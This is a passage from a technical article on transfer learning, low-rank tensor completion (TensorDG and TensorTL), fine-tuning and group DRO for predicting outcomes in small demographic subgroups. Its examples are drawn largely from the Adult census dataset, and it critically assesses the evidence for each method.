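| Black women | 1,555 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander women | 346 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| American Indian women | 119 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed, "Other" race | 46 | 0.28 | 1.72 |

The ratio is about six to one in every row, but only the smallest groups gain much in absolute terms. These figures are rough because the theory doesn't specify the constants. They also understate the error of the fresh estimate, whose variance for 119 people is 2.03σ² by Mourtada's exact formula.

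Not knowing which coefficients differ multiplies the error by ln(79), about 4.4. If a researcher knew which three differed, the error would be about 3/119, or 0.025. By the same rough estimate, correction loses its advantage once about 18 of the 79 coefficients differ.

Li and colleagues doubt that exact sparsity is realistic, because it requires two groups to have identical coefficients on most features. Their main analysis lets every coefficient differ and limits only the total size of the differences, so h becomes the sum of the absolute differences. The target group's part of the error is then, up to a constant, the smallest of s·ln(p)/n₀, h·√(ln(p)/n₀) and h². The first is the error of a Lasso fitted only to the target group's records. The last is roughly the error from leaving the pooled model uncorrected, so it is best not to correct that model when the differences are tiny.

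### Borrowing patterns instead of coefficients

Two groups can have very different coefficients that are mixtures of the same patterns. Suppose one pattern gives large positive weights to age, education and managerial jobs, and another to long hours and skilled manual work. White men's coefficients might be mostly the first pattern and American Indian women's mostly the second. If we can estimate both patterns from the source groups, a model for American Indian women needs only two more numbers, the amount of each pattern.

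Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, write a group's coefficients as

β = α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α_r·b_r

where b₁ to b_r are patterns, or directions, that all groups share, and α₁ to α_r are the group's own position on them. To find the directions, they weight each source record by its squared outcome and look for the r combinations of features that vary most in the weighted data. This can work even when each source group has only a handful of records, provided there are enough groups. They then replace the target group's d features with the r combinations and fit ordinary least squares to its records. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most

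d·r²/n₁ + r/n₂

where n₁ is the number of source records and n₂ the number of target records. The first part is the cost of learning the directions, and the second is the cost of placing the target group on them. With 79 features and three directions, the parts are about 0.022 and 0.025 for American Indian women in Adult. Their sum, 0.047, is less than half the error of the sparse correction. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) confirms the second part in a more general setting: once the directions are known precisely enough, a newcomer needs only many more records than there are directions.

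These bounds assume that the source groups are diverse, because the source data contain no information about a direction that no source group's coefficients use. For example, if working for the federal government affected pay in a particular way only for American Indian women, no number of records from White men would reveal that pattern. Each direction also has to show up in enough records. White people supply 86% of the source records in Adult, so a direction that matters only for other groups would have to be learned from about 4,600 records. Li and Zhang's TensorTL applies a related idea to groups defined by several traits at once.

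### When borrowing makes predictions worse

Negative transfer occurs when borrowing information from other groups makes predictions for the target group worse than its own records alone would. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that it becomes a risk when δ², the squared error in the estimated directions, is much larger than d/n₂, the error of a separate model fitted to the target group's n₂ records with d features. Poor directions are therefore more likely to harm predictions for a large group than for a small one. For 119 people and 79 features, the directions would have to be very bad to do worse than a separate model, but for 19,174 White men, a squared error of 0.01 in the directions would already exceed the separate model's error of 0.004.

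Li and colleagues produced negative transfer in a simulation with 150 target records, 500 features and 20 sources of 100 records each. Useful sources differed from the target on only a few coefficients, while harmful ones differed on 50. When few of the sources were useful, a naive version of Trans-Lasso that borrowed from all 20 did worse, even after its correction step, than a Lasso fitted to the target records alone.

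If λ were zero in the second step, w + δ would be the target group's own least-squares fit, and the source data would have no influence. In practice λ has to be large enough to keep out noise, so the step corrects only differences that stand out in the target group's records. It therefore handles a few large differences much better than many moderate ones.

Another defence is to choose which source groups to use. For each group, Trans-Lasso averages the product of each feature and the outcome, which measures how strongly the two go together. It then sums the squares of the largest differences between each source's averages and the target group's, and uses these sums to rank the sources by similarity. This assumes that harmful sources have different averages from the target group, whose own averages can be imprecise because they come from few people. The method also works best if the features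 are related to one another in the same way in every group. If education and occupation are linked differently among American Indian women than in the source groups, the theoretical error of the correction grows.

The ranking does not show how many sources to use, so Trans-Lasso compares models that use different numbers of them. With nine source groups, it would fit ten models for American Indian women: one with no sources, one with the most similar group, one with the two most similar, and so on. It fits them using half of the target group's records and uses the other half to weight them. Because one model uses no sources, the result can't be much worse than the target group's own Lasso, however misleading the sources are. In theory, the search adds little error, on the order of ln(9)/119, or about 0.02.

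That guarantee is weaker for groups of about a hundred, because the candidates are fitted to only about 60 people and checked on the other 60. Suppose the excess error (error beyond noise) is 0.1σ² for a transferred model and 0.3σ² for one fitted to the group's own records, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated. A comparison on 60 people would then favour the worse model about one time in eight. Trans-Lasso reduces the harm by combining the candidates instead of picking one. Li and colleagues also swap the two halves and average the results.

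A test of Trans-Lasso on real data predicted the activity of a gene called JAM2 from 1,079 other genes in various brain tissues. Each target tissue had between 126 and 237 records, similar to the smaller groups in Adult, and the other tissues supplied about 14,800. Trans-Lasso had the lowest error in every tissue, 17% below the Lasso's on average. It gained little in the pituitary gland, probably because the gene behaves differently there. In the frontal cortex, borrowing from every tissue without choosing could be worse than not borrowing. Tissues are not demographic groups, and many records came from the same donors, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what to expect with survey data. But the test shows that the defences can work with a target sample of this size.

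### When nobody knows the small group's outcomes

Trans-Lasso needs known outcomes for the target group. A hospital may have diagnoses for patients it studied years ago, but not for the minority patients it treats now. The current minority patients may differ from the earlier minority patients in their recorded features, and from the majority in how those features relate to the disease. A method designed for this case handles the two differences separately.

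The method first corrects for the change in features, using two auxiliary models. One estimates how common each kind of patient is now relative to the old data, and the other predicts the missing outcomes. The combined estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows if either model is correct, a property called double robustness. The method then starts from the majority's coefficients and adjusts them for the minority only where the difference exceeds a threshold.

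The method splits the minority data in two to guard against negative transfer when there are no outcomes to check against. It uses one half to produce a minority-only estimate and a transferred estimate, and the other half to produce a separate, noisier set of coefficients. It gives more weight to whichever estimate is closer to those coefficients, then repeats the process with the halves swapped.

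In theory, the final error is of the same order as the error of the better of the two estimates, plus some extra error from not knowing in advance which is better. If the minority's coefficients differ very little from the majority's, this extra error shrinks slightly more slowly than ordinary sampling error as the group grows. The guarantee assumes that, within each group, the relationship between the full set of recorded features and the outcome has not changed since the old data were collected, which nobody can check without new outcomes.

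The developers tested the method on two problems, neither involving survey data. The first was predicting type 2 diabetes from genetic data in a Boston hospital system. Doctors had reviewed the records of 375 White and 77 non-White patients, and the target was 1,000 non-White patients without reviewed records. The method scored 0.89 for ranking patients with diabetes above those without, compared with 0.82 for the next best method. The test had only 47 patients, so the difference could easily be chance, and "non-White" merges groups with different genetic risks. In the second problem, the "minority" was a set of protein measurements taken in acidic conditions. The method's typical error was 2.67, compared with 2.69 for the closest competitor, but it was clearly better at ranking the proteins' changes in stability.

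### Fine-tuning a model for each subgroup

For neural networks, transfer learning usually means fine-tuning. The researcher trains a network on everyone's records, then continues training on the target group's records in smaller steps, so that the network stays near where the first training left it. Like the second step of Trans-Lasso, fine-tuning adjusts a majority model with minority data, but it makes no explicit assumption about which parts of the model differ between groups.

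Hossain and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Transfer Learning for Sleep Stage Classification in Clinical Polysomnography*, tried this on overnight recordings from 100 patients at a sleep clinic. Their network labels each 30 seconds of a recording as waking or one of four sleep stages. They fine-tuned it separately for groups defined by sex, age, severity of sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing), and pairs of these traits. They scored the results with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human technicians beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

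The network trained on everybody had a kappa of 0.589. The paper reports that 35 of 37 fine-tuned models beat it, but its tables give results for 35 models, of which 31 did. The best fine-tuned model, for the eight patients under 50 without apnoea, scored 0.770. The model for the 12 women with severe apnoea scored 0.521, the lowest of the eight groups by sex and severity. The model for the 13 men with severe apnoea scored 0.639.

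The comparison can't show whether fine-tuning hurt women with severe apnoea, because the figure of 0.589 is for all 100 patients. Severe apnoea breaks up sleep and makes it harder to classify, so the original network may have scored below 0.521 on these women. The score of 0.770 doesn't prove that the younger patients gained anything either, since their sleep may have been easy to classify from the start.

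Comparing averages over the whole cohort avoids this problem, because each split divides the same 100 patients into groups. The next table weights each group's accuracy by its number of patients.

| How the patients were divided | Groups | Patients per group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 1 | 100 | 70.5% |
| Sex | 2 | 45–55 | 75.2% |
| Severity | 4 | 24–26 | 75.0% |
| Age | 3 | 33–34 | 74.5% |
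| Sex and severity | 8 | 8–16 | 74.1% |
| Age and severity | 12 | 5–14 | 73.1% |

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy in every case, but the gain was smallest for the finest division, 2.6 points compared with 4.7. The models for pairs of traits had smaller groups and also trained on two thirds of each group instead of four fifths, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the gain may also come from extra training. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen patients, in groups of the same sizes, would separate that effect from the benefit of matching patients by sex, age or severity.

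Transfer can also widen the accuracy gap between groups while barely changing overall accuracy, so a held-out check on overall accuracy would not reveal it. Salmani and Lewis, in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, compared ways of detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. One network had first learned to classify everyday photographs, and another with the same design learned from the scans alone. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups. The transferred network had larger gaps by sex and by age than both the network trained from scratch and a simpler model that was almost as accurate.

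Survey researchers have begun to use the same approach to adapt a model from one survey to another. Amini (2025), in *Transforming Social Science Research with Transfer Learning*, trained models on 42,609 respondents to the CES, the large American election survey, and fine-tuned them on 4,740 respondents to the smaller American National Election Studies. The models predicted answers, such as whether someone voted for Donald Trump, from eight features including party, age and income, with about 92% accuracy.

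Transfer could not help much with this target sample. A linear model with eight features and an intercept has nine coefficients, and estimating them from 4,740 records adds only about 0.2% to the noise variance, so a separate model would have done nearly as well. With 119 people, the same nine coefficients would add about 8%, and a model with 79 features could gain far more from transfer. The only race feature was whether a respondent was White, so the model could not adapt to any smaller racial group.

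## Can a model predict for a combination of traits it has hardly seen?

Transfer learning usually needs some records from the target group, and finely divided data may not have any. The original coding of the Adult dataset divides 32,561 people into 1,120 cells, so some cells are almost certainly empty. Predicting for a group with no training data is called domain generalisation. It is possible only if groups are related, and every cell shares traits with other cells. For example, American Indian women share a race with American Indian men and a gender with all other women.

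Li and Zhang use this overlap in a method called TensorDG, which estimates a model for an unseen cell from the models of other cells. They released it in 2023 and tested it on Adult. In 2025 they published a revised version in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and tested it on diabetes data instead.

### Two ways to fill in a missing cell

Suppose a linear model predicts education on Adult's 16-level scale, using weekly working hours, in tens, as one feature. The table gives invented coefficients for three groups, and there is no data on the fourth.

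| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| American Indian | 0.15 | ? |

One way to guess the coefficient for American Indian women is to assume that the effects of race and gender add. The coefficient is 0.05 lower for American Indian men than for White men, so it may also be 0.05 lower for American Indian women than for White women, which gives 0.11. A partially pooled model gives the same estimate when it has a shift for race, a shift for gender and no shift for the exact combination.

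The other guess is multiplicative. The coefficient for American Indian men is three quarters of the one for White men (0.15 / 0.20), and three quarters of 0.16 is 0.12. A table in which every row is a multiple of one row has rank one. More generally, a table's rank is the smallest number of patterns that can be mixed to build all its rows, and a low-rank table needs only a few.

The two guesses are close here because the known coefficients are close. If they were 0.20 for White men, 0.10 for White women and 0.08 for American Indian men, the multiplicative guess would be 0.04 and the additive guess −0.02, which imply opposite directions for the relationship. The multiplicative guess also breaks down when the coefficient for White men is near zero, because it divides by that number.

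### Using the whole list of coefficients

A single ratio between two estimated coefficients is unreliable, but a model has many coefficients, and they can all help to estimate the ratio. Suppose there are three features. The coefficients for White men are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10, and the estimates for American Indian men, which include sampling error, are 0.14, 0.31 and 0.08. The three ratios are 0.70, 0.78 and 0.80. The single multiple that fits best by least squares is

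(0.20×0.14 + 0.40×0.31 + 0.10×0.08) / (0.20² + 0.40² + 0.10²) = 0.16/0.21 = 0.76

If the coefficients for White women are 0.16, 0.30 and 0.12, the estimates for American Indian women are 0.76 times these, or about 0.12, 0.23 and 0.09. Using the first feature alone would have given 0.11 for the first coefficient. The method carries over only the relationship between the two races, so the women's coefficients don't have to be a multiple of the men's.

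With more races, the single multiple becomes a mixture. For Adult's groups by race and gender, TensorDG's calculation amounts to finding weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ such that

β(American Indian men) ≈ w₁·β(White men) + w₂·β(Black men) + w₃·β(Asian men)

where β is a group's list of 79 coefficients and "Asian" includes Pacific Islanders. The estimate for American Indian women then uses the same three weights on the lists for White, Black and Asian women. The 79 coefficients for American Indian men have to determine only three weights, so errors in individual coefficients largely average out.

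Neither the additive assumption nor the low-rank assumption implies the other. The additive assumption allows American Indians to differ from White people by any amount on each feature, as long as the difference is the same for men and women. The low-rank assumption allows the difference to vary between men and women, but requires the American Indian list to be a mixture of the lists for other races. If working for the federal government affected only American Indians, and affected men and women equally, the additive guess would be right and the low-rank guess would be wrong.

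### How many numbers does a low-rank table need?

Li and Zhang stack the lists for all groups in a table with three dimensions (feature, race and gender), called a tensor, which gives the method its name. For Adult, the table has 79 × 5 × 2 = 790 entries. It has a separate rank in each dimension, r₀ for features, r₁ for race and r₂ for gender. A small r₀ means that every group's list is a mix of a few patterns of coefficients, as in the shared-direction method of Tripuraneni and colleagues. A small r₀ alone cannot help an unseen group, because the group's mix has to be estimated from its own records. Small r₁ and r₂ make it possible to infer the mix from other groups.

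Zhang (2016), in *Cross*, worked out how many free numbers a low-rank table has. If its sides are p₀, p₁ and p₂, the count is

r₀r₁r₂ + r₀(p₀ − r₀) + r₁(p₁ − r₁) + r₂(p₂ − r₂)

The first term is the size of a small core table that describes how the patterns combine. The other terms count the loadings, which describe how much of each pattern every feature, race and gender contains. Zhang also proved that, without noise, measuring this many well-chosen entries is enough to recover the whole table.

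In their 2023 simulations, Li and Zhang used 60 features and two traits with eight categories each, which gives a table of 3,840 coefficients. With ranks of 6, 3 and 3, the formula gives 54 + 324 + 15 + 15 = 408 free numbers, or 462 without the subtractions. Either count is about a ninth of the number of coefficients. The 2025 simulations had 80 features and 10 × 15 groups with ranks of 8, 4 and 4, which reduces 12,000 coefficients to 772 free numbers.

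There is less room to reduce the number of coefficients on the Adult dataset. If its ranks were 3, 2 and 2, the 790 coefficients would reduce to 246 free numbers, 228 of which describe the feature patterns. Adult also has only two genders and five races, so a model has few categories from which to learn how they relate.

Before TensorDG, Feng, Han and Du (2021), in *Provable Adaptation across Multiway Domains via Representation Learning*, applied a low-rank table over several traits to the last layer of a neural network and tested it on images and fibre-optic sensing data. Li and Zhang describe earlier methods of this kind as either untested in theory or slow to compute. Their method handles only linear models, but it completes the table in one pass of standard matrix operations.

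### Which groups must supply data?

TensorDG can fill in missing cells only if the observed cells include a body and an arm for each trait. The body is a block of categories observed in every combination, and each arm covers all of one trait's categories. Zhang introduced both terms.

In the Adult dataset, the body could be White, Black and Asian people of both genders. The arm for race would be men, because the data include men of all five races. The arm for gender would be the three races in the body, because the data include both men and women of each. Only American Indian women and women of "Other" race would fall outside the body and arms.

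The diabetes data in the 2025 paper form a larger grid of 12 age bands by five education levels. The body is the seven oldest age bands at the three highest education levels. The arms cover every age band at those education levels, and every education level in those seven age bands. Together they include 50 of the 60 groups, all but the five youngest age bands at the two lowest education levels. The method needs some records from every category, so it could not produce a model for a race with none.

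The body also has to contain every pattern in the table. Otherwise, several completions can fit equally well, as in an example from *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023). The two-by-two table of working-hours coefficients has the same problem. If the rank may be two, any number in the missing cell is consistent with the other three.

Real tables seldom have a clean break between patterns that matter and patterns that are absent, so Simchowitz and colleagues let the importance of successive patterns fade gradually. For outcomes that depend on a pair of features through a product of two lists of numbers, they prove that predictions for unseen pairs can still become arbitrarily accurate as the data grow. But they still require, much like the condition on the body, that whatever matters in the unseen block also show up in the block where everything is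 observed.

### The algorithm

TensorDG has four steps:

1. Fit a separate least-squares model to each observed group. The theory requires splitting each group's records in half and fitting one model to each half.
2. Find the patterns in each dimension. Multiplying the estimated coefficients together shows in which directions the groups vary most. Sampling error inflates this variation, so the method subtracts the expected inflation, much as partial pooling does when it estimates τ² from the spread of group averages. It keeps the directions whose variation exceeds a threshold, and their number is the estimated rank.
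3. Estimate the loadings from the arms. For race, this means describing each race's men in terms of the patterns found in the body.
4. Multiply the patterns, core table and loadings together, which gives a list of coefficients for every cell, observed or not.

The first step splits the data to prevent a bias in the third. In the three-feature example, the ratio's denominator was the sum of the squared coefficients for White men. Sampling error in those coefficients makes their squares too large on average, so the ratio comes out too small. Multiplying estimates from one half of the data by estimates from the other half avoids this, because the errors in the two halves are unrelated. In practice, the loss of data from splitting seems to matter more than the bias. The best of the versions Li and Zhang compared in simulations used all the records in every step.

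The first step is the weak point for census data because it depends on separate models. By Mourtada's formula, a 79-feature model has a variance of about 0.71σ² for the 192 American Indian men in Adult and 0.96σ² for the 162 men of "Other" race, which is about as large as the noise. When there are too many features, Li and Zhang suggest first selecting some with a group Lasso, which keeps or drops each feature for all groups at once, so the remaining lists still form a complete table.

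### How large is the error?

The total squared error across all groups, seen and unseen, is roughly the error from estimating the table's free numbers with n records, where n is the size of a typical observed group. In the 2023 simulations, groups had 300 records each. Ignoring constant factors, the low-rank table has a total error of about (408/300)σ² = 1.4σ², or an average of 0.02σ² for each of the 64 groups. Separate models have an error of (60/300)σ² = 0.20σ² per group, and they need records from all 64. Li and Zhang prove that, for tables of this kind, no method can reduce the total error by more than a constant factor.

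The bound for a single cell is less favourable because it includes a term of about r₀/n, where n is again the size of one observed group, that does not shrink as groups are added. For American Indian women, the groups that matter most are the American Indian ones. If there are three patterns, inferring the women's position on them from the 192 men adds an error of about 3σ²/192, or 0.016σ², compared with 0.025σ² for the shared-direction method, which uses the 119 women. Li and Zhang note that TensorDG's advantage is greatest when the observed groups are much larger than the target group. In Adult, there are only 1.6 times as many American Indian men as women.

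The bounds rest on several conditions besides the low-rank one:

- Each group's outcome has to be linear in the features, and no group's features may be nearly redundant.
- Each observed group needs several times as many records as there are features.
- The patterns must be strong enough to stand out from sampling error, because the method cannot otherwise tell how many there are.
- The observed groups need to be of roughly similar size.

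Adult is far from meeting the last condition, with 19,174 White men and 162 men of "Other" race. Li and Zhang warn that the smallest observed group can determine the accuracy, and suggest leaving out groups with only a few records if the rest still form a body and arms. This would not work for American Indian women, because the smallest group that affects their estimate is American Indian men, and leaving out the men would remove all information about the race.

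### Can anyone tell when the assumption fails?

Researchers can partly check the low-rank assumption because it has observable consequences. For Adult, they would compare the rank of the men's coefficient lists for the three body races with the rank for all five. If the rank is higher for all five, American Indian men or men of "Other" race have a pattern that the body lacks, and researchers should not use the method to fill in the missing cells. Li and Zhang consider this partial check an advantage over methods that look for causal features with the same effect in every group, which they see no direct way to check.

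But the check covers only cells with data. A pattern that exists only among American Indian women would leave the men's lists unchanged, so the check would miss it. It can also miss a real pattern when the lists are noisy, as they are with 192 men and 79 features.

Studies of averages give some idea of how often combinations of traits depart from what the separate traits imply. Epidemiologists divide people into strata by several traits, then use multilevel models to measure how much of the difference between strata remains after accounting for each trait separately. *Intersectional inequalities in mental health by education, income, gender, and age* applied such a model to 53 strata of Dutch people, with between one and 66 people in each. Differences between strata made up 5.0% of the variation in mental health in 2014. That share fell to 0.1% once the model included the separate effects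 of education, income, age and gender, so the average for a combination was close to what those effects predicted when added together.

This is encouraging for the additive guess but far from conclusive. It concerns average outcomes, while TensorDG has to predict how features relate to the outcome within a cell. Only 15 of the 53 strata had 30 or more people, and the model shrinks estimates for small strata towards the additive prediction. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* also warns that if 383 of 384 strata followed the additive pattern and one departed from it strongly, the summary figures would barely reflect the exception. A method that used the additive pattern to fill in that stratum would get it wrong.

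### The additive guess for whole distributions

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, develop the additive idea for classification. Instead of adding coefficients, they add terms in the logarithm of how common each set of features is within a group. If each trait contributes its own term, then

p(x | American Indian women) ∝ p(x | American Indian men) × p(x | White women) / p(x | White men)

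where p(x | group) is how common the features x are in that group. In logarithms, this is one neighbour plus the other neighbour minus the corner they share, the same arithmetic that gave 0.11.

They prove that this recovers a missing combination whenever adding and subtracting observed combinations can produce it, and that no method can recover any others under the same assumption. With two traits of two categories each, observing three combinations is enough to recover the fourth.

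Estimating a whole distribution is hard, so their method trains a classifier that predicts all the traits at once and then adjusts it for the unseen combinations. One of the traits can be the outcome itself. In census data, the missing combination could be high earners from a small racial group, for whom Adult may have only a handful of records. In their running example, the training photographs include no water birds on a land background. On benchmark datasets, the method was more robust than other methods for groups that are rare or absent in training. A photograph plausibly combines a bird and a background, but the effects of race and gender on a career may be harder to separate.

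### Correcting the guess with a few records

Often a cell is small but not empty. For such cells, Li and Zhang extend their method with TensorTL, which uses the cell's own records to correct TensorDG's estimate, following the correction step of Trans-Lasso. TensorTL therefore starts from a model built for the particular cell, rather than from one model fitted to everyone's records as Trans-Lasso does. It allows the cell's true coefficients to differ from the low-rank table, but only on a few features.

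If three of the 79 coefficients differ for American Indian women, correcting them as in Trans-Lasso adds about 0.11σ² to the error. That is roughly seven times the 0.016σ² added by inferring the women's position from the men. When the table is right, the correction should have little effect.

TensorTL has less protection against negative transfer than the full Trans-Lasso. It always starts from the table and never compares the result with a model fitted only to the target's records. If the low-rank estimate were moderately wrong on many features, TensorTL's predictions could be worse than that model's.

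### Simulations

Li and Zhang compared TensorDG with ordinary least squares, fitted separately to each group, and with the maximin estimator on artificial tables that were exactly low-rank. The maximin estimator fits one list of coefficients meant to work in every observed group, including the one it fits worst. They repeated each setting 500 times and measured the error of the estimated coefficients.

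TensorDG had the smallest error on the unseen groups, although it used no records from them and least squares used 300 from each. Least squares with 60 features and 300 records has a variance of 0.25σ², so a method that estimates a few hundred numbers from thousands of records can be more accurate without any records from the group. TensorDG's error grew with the rank and fell as the body or arms grew, as the theory predicts.

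The maximin estimator did worst. Li and Zhang explain that it can succeed only if the unseen groups' coefficients are weighted averages of the observed groups' coefficients, with no negative weights. Low-rank tables often fail to meet this condition because the weights can be negative or add up to more than one.

In the transfer simulations, each target group had 150 records. A separate 60-feature model fitted to that many records would have a variance of 0.67σ². When the target followed the table exactly, both TensorTL and a modified version of the shared-direction method beat least squares, and TensorTL was slightly better in most settings. Li and Zhang then changed three of the target's coefficients by random amounts, typically about 0.5. After this change, the shared-direction method could be worse than least squares, while TensorTL still performed well.

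That comparison was not quite fair, because TensorTL had a correction step and its competitor did not. The 2025 version added a correction step to the shared-direction method, and the corrected method also beat the uncorrected one. The resistance to a few unusual coefficients therefore comes from the correction, while the table itself adds the slight advantage that TensorTL had when the target followed the table.

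These simulations show that the method works when its main assumption holds and can handle departures from it on three of 60 features. They cannot establish whether coefficients for real demographic groups form a low-rank table.

### The Adult experiment

Li and Zhang tested the method on people in their 2023 paper, by predicting education in Adult from a person's other features. The outcome runs from 1 (preschool) to 16 (doctorate). They grouped people in two ways, and each time treated the two smallest cells as the targets:

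- By race and gender, the targets were the 119 American Indian women and the 109 women of "Other" race.
- By race and marital status, the targets were the 83 American Indians and the 46 people of "Other" race who were divorced, separated or widowed.

Many of the 79 features overlapped, so the researchers first used the Lasso to remove those that did not predict education in the observed groups. The table shows the data used to fit each method and how the method compared with the benchmark, a Lasso fitted only to the target cell.

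| Method | Records from other cells | Records from the target cell | Compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-group Lasso | No | Yes | The benchmark |
| TensorDG | Yes | No | Lower error in all four cells |
| TensorTL | Yes | Yes | Lower error in all four cells |
| Maximin | Yes | No | No better in three of four cells |
| Shared directions | Yes | Yes | No better in three of four cells |

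TensorDG's result is more striking because the model was trained without data on American Indian women, yet it predicted their education better than a model fitted to them. TensorTL did slightly better than TensorDG for this group, which suggests that the group's coefficients depart somewhat from the low-rank table. The two unsuccessful methods also had large standard errors, so their results varied a lot from person to person.

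Four wins out of four are weaker evidence than they look. If two methods were equally good and the cells were unrelated, a given one would win all four comparisons by luck one time in 16. But the cells overlap, because some American Indian women are divorced, separated or widowed and so belong to two of them. TensorTL's four wins are not separate evidence either, since it starts from TensorDG's estimate. If the researchers tested on Adult's own test records, the four cells would have had only about 60, 55, 42 and 23 people.

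The results are more sensitive to a few individuals because Li and Zhang divided each person's squared error by the square of that person's education level. An error of one level adds 1/16 for someone at level 4, who left school in seventh or eighth grade, which is more than ten times the 1/169 it adds for someone at level 13, who has a bachelor's degree. In a cell with 23 test records, one or two people with little schooling could determine which method has the lower error.

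The most serious limitation is the benchmark. A separate model with 79 features fitted to 46 to 119 people is weak, even with a Lasso, and many kinds of borrowing might beat it. None of the five methods was an ordinary pooled model or a partially pooled model with shifts for race and gender. In the earlier example where all 79 coefficients differed moderately, the pooled model added only about 0.33σ² to the error for American Indian women, compared with 2.03σ² for separate least squares. The experiment therefore supports borrowing in general, but it doesn't show that the low-rank table is a better way to borrow than these simpler models.

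The experiment also does not measure the accuracy gap, because Li and Zhang reported errors only for the four target cells and not for White men. Borrowing information from other groups would do little to improve predictions for the 19,174 White men, so lower errors in the small cells would probably narrow any gap. But the experiment does not show whether predictions for the small cells were worse to begin with.

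Other choices limit how far the results extend. The models were linear and treated the step from education level 8 to 9 as equal to the step from 15 to 16. The features included occupation and income, which partly result from education, so the coefficients may not behave like those of a model that predicts income.

A more informative test would hold out a large group. Adult has 1,555 training records for Black women, enough to fit a separate 79-feature model with a variance of only about 0.05σ². Researchers could leave those records out, build coefficients for Black women from the records of Black men and of women of other races, and compare them with the coefficients fitted directly. About 780 test records would be available to measure the error. If the method failed for Black women, there would be little reason to trust it for American Indian women.

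### The diabetes experiment

The 2025 paper switched to data on 70,692 people from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a US telephone survey on health, to predict who has diabetes. It divided people into 60 groups by age and education and treated groups with more than 100 people as observed. The remaining target groups had at most 100 people each, much like the small cells in Adult. Li and Zhang used half of each target group for testing and, where a method needed it, the other half for training.

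Because the outcome is yes or no, a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty replaced least squares. Across the target groups, TensorDG classified people significantly more accurately than maximin, and it also did better than a separate logistic regression for each group. TensorTL did better than the shared-direction method both with and without a correction step. The check of the low-rank assumption showed no obvious violation.

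This is a better test of the table than Adult's five races and two genders, because 12 age bands and five education levels give the method more categories to learn from. The comparison with the corrected shared-direction method is also fairer than the one in the Adult experiment. But it is easier to share information across ages than across races, because people in neighbouring age bands are likely to have similar coefficients, while races have no natural order. The new experiment also left out an ordinary pooled model and again reported errors only for the target groups.

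## Does training for the worst-predicted group close the gap?

Low-rank tables and transfer learning give different groups different coefficients. Reweighting, group DRO, the maximin estimator and invariant risk minimisation instead keep one model for everyone and change the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all records, so the 119 American Indian women in Adult have 0.4% of the weight.

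### Reweighting

Let L_g(θ) be the average error in group g of a model with coefficients θ. Training can then minimise

Σ_g q_g·L_g(θ)

where the weights q_g add up to 1. Ordinary training sets each weight to the group's share of the records, while reweighting gives small groups more than their share.

Suppose again that a year of age goes with $300 more in earnings for American Indian women and $400 more for everyone else in Adult. If a model has only one age coefficient, it will fall between these two values, at a point that depends on q, the share of the total weight given to American Indian women. The table assumes that the features have the same distribution in both groups. "Effective records" is the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate, 1/(q²/119 + (1 − q)²/32,442).

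| Weight on American Indian women | Age coefficient | Effective records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (ordinary training) | $400 | 32,561 |
| 10% | $390 | 9,200 |
| 50% | $350 | 474 |
| 90% | $310 | 147 |
| 100% (separate model) | $300 | 119 |

A larger weight removes more of the bias for American Indian women but raises the variance, until the result is the separate model, whose variance with 20 features is 0.20σ². The weights add no information about the 119 women. Dwork and colleagues' weighted models have the same tradeoff between bias and variance, but they use one model per group, whereas a single reweighted model also moves everyone else's coefficient away from $400.

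Group weights affect a model only if it cannot fit every training record exactly. A neural network large enough to fit them all has no training error in any group, so it does equally well under any weights. Stopping training early or penalising large coefficients prevents a perfect fit, so the weights have an effect.

### Group DRO

Group DRO chooses the weights from the errors themselves. It solves

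min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g·L_g(θ)

A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest error. The whole problem therefore amounts to making the highest group error as low as possible. Training alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Compute each group's average error L_g with the current coefficients.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η·L_g), where η is a small number such as 0.1, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
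3. Change the coefficients slightly in the direction that most reduces Σ_g q_g·L_g, and return to step 1.

Suppose American Indian women start with their 0.4% share of the weight and have an error of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for everyone else. With η at 0.1, each round multiplies their weight relative to the others' by about 1.03. If the errors stayed the same, their weight would reach 7% after 100 rounds and 60% after 200. In practice, their error falls as their weight grows, and the weights settle when neither side can improve.

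Group DRO guards against what *ProME* (2026) calls subpopulation shift, in which the groups' shares change but the distribution within each group stays fixed. If American Indian women went from 0.4% to 10% of the population, and their error were 10 points higher than everyone else's, a fixed model's average error would rise by about one point. The method assumes that the training records represent each group well, and 119 people may be too few for that.

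Training for the worst-predicted group also assumes that someone has defined the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared several ways of dividing people in image and text data. Some divisions improved fairness, while others lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap, with both group DRO and resampling.

The worst-predicted group can be a large one. Suppose the noise in yearly earnings has a standard deviation of $20,000 for everyone else and $19,000 for American Indian women. The women then have the lower total error even if the model uses everyone else's age coefficient. Group DRO would set the coefficient at $400, the value that best fits everyone else, and the women's data would have no effect on it.

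A common variant deliberately gives more weight to small groups, because a small group's training error understates its error on new people. It adds C/√n_g to each group's error, where n_g is the number of people in the group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses C = 5, which adds 0.46 for a group of 119 people and 0.04 for a group of 19,174.

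### The maximin estimator

The maximin estimator avoids the problem of unequal noise by looking at how much a model improves on using no features at all. For a single feature with variance v, a group's true coefficient β and a model's coefficient b, the improvement in squared error is

v·(β² − (β − b)²)

The noise is the same with and without the feature, so it cancels. The estimator is the b that maximizes the smallest improvement across groups.

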